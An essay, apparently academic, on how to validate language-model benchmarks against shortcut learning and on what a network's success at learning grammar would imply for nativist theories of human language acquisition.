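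In people, reasoning ability and working memory are correlated. If a model did very well on a reasoning test and badly on a memory test, the mismatch could mean that the reasoning test is faulty or that the human pattern doesn't hold for models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, since AI researchers have only begun to validate their benchmarks.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, provide evidence for that last claim. They used keywords and a language model to narrow down 46,114 articles from leading conferences, and 29 experts then selected and reviewed 445 that introduced benchmarks. Of these, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages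 are approximate because the reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 articles that two of them had coded.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, several of which concern shortcuts. These are to control for skills the test isn't meant to measure, include items that target known weaknesses of language models, check whether the test items appeared in the training text, and look for patterns in the errors.

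The correlations that the network account relies on can mislead when models differ greatly in size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks, such as tracking shuffled objects and detecting sarcasm. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A standard statistical method that explains many scores by a few underlying abilities attributed 72% of the shared variation to one factor. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on that factor, so it may reflect size more than any particular ability.

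Kearns proposed a model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores:

abilities = weights × log(number of parameters) + remainder

scores = loadings × abilities + error

The loadings describe how much each task depends on each ability. Kearns also replaced the usual straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped one. The dominant factor then split into factors that explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The S-shaped curve probably caused this split, because a version that kept the curve but left out size gave almost the same result. Kearns's model predicted scores on unseen tasks better than a rival method in 12 of 19 cases, but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

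A strong correlation between two grammar tests is weak evidence that both measure grammar, because larger networks might learn more of everything, including shortcuts. The correlation would be more convincing if it held among models of the same size and if the grammar scores correlated much less with scores on tests of unrelated abilities.

### Baselines that lack the knowledge

The simplest practical check is to run a system without the target knowledge on the same test, as Vázquez Martínez and colleagues did with 5-gram models. *SEA-NLI* (2026) applies this check to a test of Southeast Asian cultural knowledge. Each item has two sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The system without cultural knowledge is a baseline that uses only the number of words the sentences share. It answers "implies" when the overlap is high,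 "contradicts" when it is moderate and "neither" when it is low.

On the unfiltered items, this method scored 56.95% on F1, a measure that penalizes both wrong uses of a label and missed cases. Guessing among three equally common labels would score about 33%. After the researchers filtered and refined the items, the same method scored 54.09% on the normal version and 39.66% on the hard version. Most of the improvement was therefore in the hard version, and shared words could still partly explain a good score on the normal one.

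If a baseline that uses one shortcut fails the test, that shortcut alone can't produce a high score, but shortcuts the baseline can't use still might. A baseline's success shows that a shortcut is available, though a given network may not use it. The check is most informative when the baseline learns from the same text as the network, because it then shows which shortcuts can be learned from that text.

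### Items on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer

To find out whether a network uses an available shortcut, researchers can write items on which the shortcut and the knowledge lead to opposite answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for the same kind of inference task. Their networks had learned from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs with labels. In MNLI, a sentence whose words all appear in the one before it usually follows from it. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that fit this pattern and only 261 that contradict it. A network could therefore do well by looking for shared words:

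- "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge."
- "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply "The actor paid the judge."

McCoy and colleagues wrote templates for this shortcut and two narrower versions of it, and used them to generate 30,000 sentence pairs. The shortcut gave the right answer for only half of the pairs. They chose nouns and verbs that made every sentence plausible, so that a network couldn't succeed just by rejecting odd statements.

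All four networks had scored well on MNLI. On the new pairs, they were almost always right when the shortcut gave the right answer. When the shortcut gave the wrong answer, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. Scores that far below chance are more informative than scores near chance because they show that the networks were consistently following a wrong rule. Even BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% on pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

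A later experiment shows that two versions of BERT can score almost the same on MNLI, the ordinary test, yet behave very differently when a shortcut stops working. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches for shortcuts automatically and adjusts training to discourage them. With this method, BERT's MNLI score hardly changed, going from 84.6% to 83.7%, but its score on pairs where shared words suggest the wrong answer rose from 9.5% to 54.3%. The higher score is still close to chance and varied widely between training runs, so the network had not mastered the task.

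The same method would help with BLiMP's agreement items, in which the subject is always the first noun. A researcher could add pairs such as these:

- Acceptable: Behind the houses the dog sleeps.
- Unacceptable: Behind the houses the dog sleep.

A network that makes the verb agree with the first noun, "houses", would choose the wrong sentence. But a network that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun would still pass, so the test would also need sentences with a different noun between the subject and the verb.

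Test items on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer rule out only the shortcuts their author thought of. They also need a matching set on which the shortcut gives the right answer. Otherwise a network could pass McCoy and colleagues' test by always answering that the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

### Changes to familiar items

A network may also do well because the test items, or close copies of them, were in its training text. Researchers can check for this by changing details that shouldn't affect the answer. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) did this with mathematics problems for schoolchildren. It turned 100 problems from a popular benchmark into templates that keep the solution steps but let the names and numbers vary (*LPDS*, 2026).

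The results attracted attention because some models did much worse on altered problems. According to *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), a single added clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. When that paper tested newer models on the same 100 problems with distracting material added, only GPT-4o mini's performance collapsed.

*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examined the effect of the new names and numbers in 20 models and found it statistically significant in only eight. The altered problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which partly or fully explained the drop in accuracy in several of those models. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so even a person who understood the problem perfectly might make more mistakes. Only two of the models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training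 data.

A lower score on altered test items is evidence of memorization only if the new items are no harder than the old ones. A steady score shows that the model hadn't just memorized the answers, but the model may still be using a shortcut that works on both versions. For instance, picking the sentence whose third-last word is "the" would work just as well if Zorro's templates were filled with new vocabulary.

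### Languages invented for the test

Researchers can also invent a task that is unlikely to appear in any training text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to GPT-4o and several open models and had them write in those languages without seeing any example outputs. They were arguing against the view that language models only recombine superficial patterns, such as which words tend to occur together.

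In one experiment, researchers gave models a list of rare letter pairs and instructed them either to write an ordinary English story or to treat the pairs as the building blocks of a new language. If models just repeated whatever appeared in a prompt, the two instructions should have had similar effects. In GPT-4o's typical story, rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs under the first instruction and 57% under the second. Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference.

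A harder task was to translate between two invented systems. In one, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the other, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. The full task had about 15 such constraints, and a second version, written mostly in numbers and punctuation, had about 17. On the second version, Qwen's typical output with step-by-step reasoning switched on had a similarity of 0.65 to the correct answer, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and the two weakest models scored 0. Qwen occasionally produced an exact match.

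Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts. They used word-sequence counts from these collections to continue 12 versions of the translation prompts. The counts produced part of a correct answer for one version, and for none when word order mattered. The researchers acknowledge that these checks can't prove a model never saw similar tasks, but argue that the checks make it much less likely.

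The exact matches are the strongest evidence here. Most of the translation results were compared with random strings, which are easy to beat. A model could beat that baseline by producing the right letters in roughly the right places, without converting the tenses. A baseline that copied the endings unchanged would have been harder to beat.

Zimmerman and colleagues present their result as an existence proof that models can form some abstractions, and it supports that conclusion. They don't present it as proof that models understand language as people do. The result doesn't bear on how children learn grammar, because the models were trained on far more words than any child hears.

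### Training text without direct examples

Researchers who train their own model can control what it sees. Warstadt filtered complex questions out of the training text, and PoSH-Bench removed direct examples, to test what a model can learn from indirect evidence. Such filtering also works as a check on the test, because a model can't pass by recalling sentences that were never in its training text.

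An easier version of this check leaves the training text unchanged and uses test items that don't occur in it. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025), in *BabyLM's First Constructions*, did this with phrases such as "day upon day", which repeat a noun on both sides of a preposition. They generated new phrases of this kind and kept those that people found acceptable and that didn't occur in GPT-BERT's training text of 100 million words. When they hid one of the nouns in phrases with "upon", the model gave the right word an average probability of 81%. A version trained on 10 million words gave it only about 18%.

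The larger model could not have memorized these phrases, but it might have learned to copy the other noun whenever "upon" appeared. Knowing the construction includes knowing when to copy the noun and when not to, as in "The child relied upon the teacher". Also testing the model on such sentences would show whether it had learned both.

Removing direct examples doesn't rule out shortcuts that a model can learn from other sentences. The early bigram model had no direct examples either, and it passed by using the word pairs "who is" and "that is". So researchers should train their simple baselines on the filtered text too.

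### Interventions

The checks so far compare a model's answers on different items or after different training. Researchers can also change one thing in a sentence, or in the network itself, and see what happens to the model's predictions. Rozner and colleagues did this by hiding words. They measured how much word j affects the model's prediction of word i:

effect of j on i = JSD(prediction with i hidden, prediction with i and j hidden)

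Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how different two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they are identical, so a word that doesn't change the predicted probabilities has a measured effect of zero.

They applied this to sentences such as "I was so happy that I won that I smiled." The second "that" belongs with "so" and introduces the result of being so happy, while the first introduces the reason for being happy. If a model has learned the construction, hiding the second "that" should affect its prediction of "so" more than hiding the first does.

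The GPT-BERT model trained on 100 million words showed this pattern in 93.5% of the sentences, and the one trained on 10 million words in 87.1%. A preference for nearby words can't explain these results, because the first "that" is closer to "so". But if the relevant "that" always comes last, as it does in this example, a model could succeed by linking "so" to the last "that". The set also seems to have been small, since every reported percentage matches a whole number of sentences out of 31.

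A weaker model, trained on 100 million words, linked "so" to the right "that" in 71% of the sentences, but did slightly worse than chance at distinguishing this construction from similar-looking ones such as "I was so certain that I saw you." Rozner and colleagues suggest that models learn which "that" matters before they learn when "so" is required. The results could also mean that one of the two tests is a poor measure of the construction.

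Hiding a word shows which parts of the sentence a prediction depends on, but not how the network uses them. Interventions inside the network, such as Ahuja and colleagues' experiment switching off attention heads, come closer to showing this, and so to meeting Borsboom's demand that the attribute cause the score. Freiesleben points out that such methods have mostly explained narrow behaviours, not broad abilities such as reasoning, but this is less of a problem for a test of one grammatical rule. Still, finding a component that affects the network's performance on agreement doesn't settle what the component does, because one that detects the first noun in a sentence would also affect it.

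### Shortcuts nobody has thought of

No finite set of checks can exclude every shortcut, because any set of test results is consistent with many rules, and a critic can always suggest one that nobody has tested. Cronbach and Meehl accepted this limit for psychology, writing that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'". They thought researchers should estimate how valid a test is instead of declaring it valid.

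Each good check lowers f, the probability that a model without the knowledge passes the test. Suppose that among models that lack a certain grammar rule, 30% would pass an ordinary test by using familiar word pairs, 10% by using the first noun, and 5% by using an unidentified shortcut. If no model uses more than one shortcut, f is 0.45. Suppose also that 90% of models with the knowledge pass, and that a particular model has a 0.2 probability of having it.

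Researchers then add items on which both known shortcuts fail. Only the 5% can still pass without the knowledge. The new items are harder, so the pass rate for models with the knowledge falls to 75%.

| | Ordinary test | With added items | With added items, if unknown shortcuts are more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| f | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| A pass multiplies the odds by | 2 | 15 | 3.75 |
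| Probability of the knowledge after a pass | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

In the last column, 20% of the models without the knowledge use an unidentified shortcut. The same pass then makes it about equally likely that a model has the knowledge or lacks it. The main remaining dispute is over how common such shortcuts are, which nobody can measure directly. New kinds of items have exposed shortcuts in the bigram model, in BERT and in the image networks that Mayo discussed, so it would be rash to assume that few are left after one round of checks. The estimated share of models using such shortcuts can fall as a model passes tests written by people trying to make it fail.

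Using different kinds of checks helps more than repeating one kind. A baseline, a set of conflicting items and an intervention have different weaknesses, so a model without the knowledge is less likely to pass all three.

The objection that a model passed a test by using a shortcut is strongest when a paper reports only a high score. It is much weaker when the critic can't name a shortcut that fits the results, or when the only one that fits is so elaborate that training would be unlikely to produce it. A shortcut that elaborate may also be hard to distinguish from the knowledge itself.

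### The same standard for people

People can pass tests by shortcuts too. Cronbach and Meehl describe a spatial ability test on which some people's scores differed because they tended to mark many figures as similar, and a reasoning test strongly affected by a habit of answering "probably true" instead of "certainly true". Students can now copy an AI's answers, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes as an unusually powerful way to make a test easier for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure.

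Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to measure validity with nomological networks, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown. So it would be unfair to reject a result about language models only because its test falls short of a standard that tests of people rarely meet.

The same test can deserve more trust when a person takes it. Mancoridis and colleagues argued that people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of familiar ways, and test designers have long practice in catching them. We also know much more about the person. An English speaker who passes a short test of question formation asks new questions every day, many of them unlike anything in the test. We have no such evidence for a network that has only ranked pairs of sentences. So f is usually lower for people,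 even on identical items.

An equal standard therefore means requiring an equally low f, which may take more checks for a network than for a person. Cronbach and Meehl, following Harold Gulliksen, held that a test remains valid if coaching improves both the score and the student's schoolwork, but not if it improves only the score. Similarly, researchers can check whether training a model on benchmark-like sentences also helps it with other kinds of sentences.

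Tests of children should meet the same standard. A three-year-old who interprets "himself" correctly might be choosing the nearest male noun instead of following the grammatical rule. If a test never separates the two rules, a child's success is as ambiguous as a network's. The best comparison gives both children and networks sentences for which the two rules give different answers. If three-year-olds also choose the nearest male noun, a network that does the same has done no worse, and nobody should credit either with the adult rule.

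## What a sound success says about the human mind

Suppose a network satisfies all three premises for English yes/no questions. It had no advantage over a child, it passed the test, and only a learner that had mastered the main-clause rule could have passed. It also lacked a hierarchical bias, the preference for rules about phrases that nativists say children need. No network has done all of this yet. If one did, we might be tempted by any of four conclusions, where T is command of the rule and A is the hierarchical bias:

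1. Some learner can acquire T without A.
2. Humans do not need A to learn T.
3. Humans do not have A.
4. Humans learn T as the model does.

The existence proof supports conclusions 1 and 2. The network is a learner that acquired T without A, so conclusion 1 follows. Conclusion 2 follows if people have everything that helped the network and their additional advantages don't interfere with learning T.

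Conclusion 3 doesn't follow, because people can have things they don't need. Most people have two kidneys, although living donors can manage with one. Warstadt and Bowman themselves caution that something learnable may still be innate. An inborn preference for rules about phrases might make learning faster, or explain why nearly every child finds the rule when only some networks do.

A success would still matter to conclusion 3, because it would remove one reason for believing in A. In *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues set out four premises of the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, one of which is that no general-purpose learning process favours the right generalization over its rivals. The imaginary network would make that premise false for question formation, so the argument would no longer support the belief that children have A. Whether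 people should then give up that belief depends on their other evidence.

Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, describes some. Across languages, rules of syntax overwhelmingly depend on phrases, and rules that depend only on word order are rare or nonexistent. We would expect this pattern if all children had A. Another of his examples involves words such as "every" and "most". To find out whether every boy smokes, we only have to check the boys. No known language has a word like his invented "gleeb", where "Gleeb boys smoke" would mean that there are more boys than smokers. To check that, we would also have to count smokers who aren't boys. The idea isn't hard to grasp, since the verb "outnumber" expresses it. Katzir argues that innate restrictions explain such gaps and that language models have no bias that would explain them.

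A network that learned English perfectly would not weaken this evidence, but the patterns may have some other source. Wilcox and colleagues describe the view that people's inborn biases concern meaning or logic, and that rules about phrases emerge from these biases. If that view is right, languages could favour rules about phrases even though people lack A.

### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

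Conclusion 4 is about mechanism. Researchers who compare networks with people sometimes infer a shared mechanism from similar behaviour, and Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, express the inference in formal logic. Their examples come mostly from research on vision and the brain. Let P mean that a model matches data on human behaviour or brain activity, and Q that the model does what humans do:

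P → Q (if P, then Q)

P

Therefore Q

The reasoning is valid, but Guest and Martin reject its first premise, that a model matching human data does what humans do (P → Q). A digital clock and a clockwork clock can look the same and show the same time, yet nobody could learn how the gears work by studying the chip. Guest and Martin find it more plausible that a model which does what humans do will match human data (Q → P). But inferring Q from Q → P and P is a fallacy called affirming the consequent.

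Guest and Martin add that researchers apply P → Q inconsistently, treating a match as evidence that a network works like a person but a mismatch as a reason to adjust the network. If P → Q were true, no model could match human data without doing what humans do. Image-recognition networks plainly differ from people in some ways. For example, one may label a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after changes to the pixels that no person can see. Researchers say that the network needs different training, or that its error is more human-like than it looks, but they seldom conclude that the claimed match was mistaken.

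The charge of inconsistency is fair, but the charge of fallacy is too strong when researchers mean only that a match makes Q more probable. Guest and Martin acknowledge that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form. A match is weaker evidence for Q the more often systems with other mechanisms would match too. Clocks of every kind show the time, so the fact that two clocks match is almost no evidence that they share a mechanism.

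None of this affects conclusion 1, which isn't about what happens inside people. Conclusion 1 even relies on the possibility that Guest and Martin emphasize, that different mechanisms can do the same job. For example, a digital clock disproves the claim that a clock needs a spring, even though it doesn't show how clockwork works.

Their critique does bear on the premises. Premise 3 depends on inferring that a network knows a rule from the fact that it answers as a person who knew the rule would, which is another step from P to Q. A different mechanism might also be a better one, which would make premise 1 false. Kodner, Payne and Heinz point out in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that networks learn by backpropagation, which traces each error back through the layers to work out how to change every weight. Neuroscientists generally doubt that the brain can do this. If children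 have nothing equally effective, the network had an advantage, and its success would establish conclusion 1 but not conclusion 2.

Like Yedetore and colleagues, Kodner and colleagues think failures are more informative than successes. They argue that a success can't show that a network is a good model of cognition unless there are independent reasons to think so, while a failure proves that this particular network, trained in this way, is not a good model. They are right about conclusion 4, but Warstadt and Bowman were defending conclusion 2.

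Wilcox and colleagues' tests of GPT-2 illustrate the difference. One test concerned "any", which needs a negative word in the right structural position. "No author that the senators liked has had any success" is acceptable, but "The author that no senators liked has had any success" is not. GPT-2 scored at least 97% on each comparison. After "The author with the senators hurt", it correctly preferred "himself" to "themselves" 89% of the time, but it preferred "herself" to "themselves" only 21% of the time. GPT-2 is plainly wrong as a theory of how English speakers use reflexives. In an existence proof, the failure with "herself" leaves that case unproven but does not weaken the result for "any". Neither result could establish conclusion 2, because GPT-2 had trained on about eight lifetimes' worth of language.

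### How something could happen

Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe a way something could come about, from how-actually explanations, which identify the process that really produces it. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, apply this distinction to language models. Their example, taken from the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of residential segregation.

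Schelling placed two kinds of agent on a grid. An agent moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. The threshold can be low, such as one third, so an agent with eight neighbours stays put when only three are like it. But each move changes the mix of neighbours around both the old and new locations, and some of the agents there then move too. The grid can end up divided into large blocks of one kind.

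Schelling's model undermined the belief that segregation must result from strong racist preferences or systematic discrimination. Schelling made no effort to show that his grid resembled a real city, and the model is not evidence that any city became segregated in this way. Discrimination could still have caused segregation in every actual case.

An existence proof about language works the same way, with T in place of segregation and A in place of strong prejudice. Schelling's result corresponds to conclusion 1 and leaves conclusions 3 and 4 open.

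Suzuki and Sugawara, following Grüne-Yanoff, hold that a model can justify being less confident that something is necessary, even if the model resembles nothing in the world, as long as informed people find its scenario credible. With language models, credibility depends partly on assumptions from outside the model, such as what we can infer about grammar from a sentence's probability. A result is also more credible if networks with different designs and training texts all produce it.

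How closely the model must resemble a child depends on which claim about the need for innate grammar it is meant to refute. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, separates a strong claim from a weaker one. The strong claim is that no learner could acquire grammar from examples alone without innate grammatical knowledge. Some linguists have based it on E. Mark Gold's 1967 proof that, for many classes of languages, no learner can be sure of settling on the right grammar from correct sentences alone. Millière considers this a misuse of Gold's theorem, because its assumptions are very unlikely to hold for real language learning. A network without innate grammar that learns the rules from examples is a counterexample to the strong claim, however much text it needed.

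The weaker claim is about children, who have to learn from what they hear, so refuting it requires a model with no advantage over them. Millière judges that the strong claim is not well supported and that the evidence against weaker forms of nativism is still tentative. Yang and colleagues' results with a child's amount of text, published two years later, give little reason to revise the second judgment.

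### What conclusion 4 would take

Suzuki and Sugawara adopt two requirements from Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins for a language model to count as a how-actually explanation. The model must take the same kind of input as people and predict their behaviour broadly. Its internal workings must also correspond to the brain's under the same kinds of mathematical transformation that relate one person's brain to another's.

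Current models fall short of both. People slow down at sentences that mislead them about structure, such as "The old man the walls", where "man" is the verb. Suzuki and Sugawara cite a 2024 study in which models' word probabilities consistently underpredicted this slowdown. The evidence from brain recordings is disputed. One group found that trained transformers predicted a substantial part of people's brain responses to sentences, but untrained transformers also predicted part of them, though less. Another group reanalysed the same data and attributed much of the match to simple features such as sentence length and a word's position.

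Mistakes can also distinguish two learners that end up with the same knowledge. Kodner and colleagues review studies of children who have learned a regular ending and apply it too widely, saying "feeled" for "felt". Such forms make up 5% to 10% of what children produce in the studies of English, German and Spanish. The opposite mistake, such as "wang" as the past tense of "wing", occurs about 0.2% of the time in English. Neural networks have failed to reproduce this imbalance since the 1980s. A network that mastered the past tense from a child's vocabulary, but made different mistakes from children while learning, would support conclusion 2 and count against conclusion 4.

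Suzuki and Sugawara treat the two kinds of explanation as ends of a continuum and see the BabyLM Challenge as movement towards the how-actually end. This conflates two kinds of progress. Limiting a model's training text removes an advantage it has over children, which strengthens the inference to conclusion 2, but a model trained within the limit could still learn by a process quite unlike a child's.

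### Whether language models refute Chomsky

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Their success, he wrote in a passage quoted by Millière, "undermines virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language." His best argument is that the models acquired grammar without being given explicit grammatical rules, and with an architecture he calls "relatively unconstrained".

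Some of Chomsky's followers had said that statistical methods could not learn grammar without certain built-in formal structures. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) cites a 2015 review which held that, without such structures, these methods could not distinguish the acceptable question "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" from the unacceptable "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" Networks without those structures now write fluent, grammatical English, which should lower confidence in predictions of that kind.

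Success after training on trillions of words supports conclusion 1 at most, but Chomsky's approach also includes claims about what children have and how they learn. Suzuki and Sugawara object that Piantadosi mistakes a how-possibly explanation for a how-actually one, and Millière calls Piantadosi's claim "somewhat premature". Piantadosi expected training on small amounts of text to improve. Kodner and colleagues, writing before the first BabyLM Challenge, thought this too optimistic because engineers had little reason to give up large datasets. The challenge has since produced small models with high scores, though partly on BLiMP, which Kodner and colleagues had already criticized for allowing shortcuts.

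Kodner and colleagues also argue from the mathematics of learning. A learner must trade off the range of patterns it can acquire, the kinds of data it can learn from, and the time and data it needs. No learner can acquire every computable pattern from arbitrary data with feasible resources. A child who learns quickly must therefore start with a restricted set of possibilities, and Kodner and colleagues take this as firm support for the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument.

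The mathematics shows that children need some restriction, but it could be one of the soft, general-purpose preferences that Futrell and Mahowald describe. A large network can represent a huge variety of patterns, including useless ones that only memorize the training data, but training tends to steer it towards simple patterns. Children might likewise be able to represent many wrong grammars but be unlikely to settle on them.

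### Whether they are irrelevant

On the opposite side, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are not about natural language*, call language models "useless for linguistics". Kodner and colleagues compare the models to aeroplanes, which are a poor guide to how birds fly. This comparison works well against conclusion 4, since children don't read trillions of words, just as birds don't burn jet fuel. But aeroplanes also show that flight is possible without flapping wings, and Kodner and colleagues themselves allow that models "offer existence proofs about procedures that may underlie some cognitive function".

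Katzir also thinks that language models are bad theories of human language, but he still considers them relevant. He argues that a model even remotely like a person should learn what people learn from the same amount of language. In 2023 he asked GPT-4 to choose between two sentences, and it preferred the one that broke the rule about gaps in joined phrases. He takes such failures as evidence that children have innate biases that the models lack, though he grants that the knowledge might in principle be learnable from data.

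If a model's failure makes innate biases in children more likely, a success under the same conditions must make them less likely. This follows from the same equation that Rushing used against critics of language models. Katzir says that a larger GPT trained on more data would change nothing, which is consistent because the conditions would be different. He could not say the same of a model that succeeded after training on as much language as a child hears.

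### The middle position and its critics

Futrell and Mahowald hold that language models are useful evidence about language but don't replace linguistic theory. Their best argument starts with linguists' earlier reasoning that learners must have strict formal restrictions, and that these might also explain why languages resemble one another. If learning doesn't require such restrictions, people may have them anyway. Futrell and Mahowald call this "still a viable hypothesis" but say that it "loses its elegance". So they accept that conclusion 3 doesn't follow from conclusion 2, but explain why conclusion 2 should still matter to linguists.

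They go further and argue that those who credit children's fast learning to innate grammar now bear the burden of proof. Researchers have built grammatical structure into networks, which then learned from somewhat less text but remained far behind children. This is an argument from failure, with the usual weakness that the researchers may have built in the wrong structure or built it in badly.

Lidz and Howitt, in *LLMs are not children*, object that the models' limited success falls short of what formal linguistic theory explains about the character of human languages and the course of children's learning. They read Futrell and Mahowald as urging linguists to move away from the formal structures of Chomsky's tradition. In a reply to their critics, Futrell and Mahowald deny this, writing that linguistic theory contains the best available account of what speakers know and that their own experiments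 depended on it. But they also think the models' success should give more credence to a rival tradition, which explains grammar through patterns of use.

Lidz and Howitt's point about the course of learning is a good reason to reject conclusion 4. It is a weaker objection to Futrell and Mahowald's argument about strict restrictions, which depends only on conclusions 1 and 2.

Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, accepts language models as tools but thinks that calling them cognitive models overstates the case. In a thought experiment that Futrell and Mahowald discuss, he imagines aliens who learned to produce language by reading all the text ever written, and asks why anyone would expect their minds to work like ours. Futrell and Mahowald answer with one of Resnik's own examples. Sharks find prey by sensing electric fields, and dolphins by sound. Dolphin scientists who examined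 a shark would still learn a great deal, because they would have to reconsider what catching prey requires. This is a good answer, but it defends the models as evidence about what a task requires, which is much closer to conclusion 1 than to conclusion 4.

Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, doubts that the two sides are discussing the same thing. Every learner depends on both inborn biases and data, so Hao considers innate versus data-driven learning a false choice. Researchers can avoid this problem by naming a particular bias, as the definition of A does.

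Hao also argues that the unacceptable sentence in a test is often a mistake that only some learners would make. A learner that forms questions by moving words might produce "Will the subjects who act as controls will be paid?" Most language models have no operation for moving a word, so they could prefer the correct question without the wrong rule ever having been an option. But the experiments on question formation suggest that networks can lean towards the wrong rule. Yedetore and colleagues' models, trained on speech to children, most often favoured a question with the first auxiliary at the front.

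Hao's point about minimal pairs is harder to dismiss. A child may need some sign that a rule is wrong in order to reject it, whereas a model can rank two sentences just by finding one less likely. A network that passes a minimal-pair test shows that a learner can acquire the ranking without A. But children can also form new questions, and a network would have to do the same to show that children could learn this without A.
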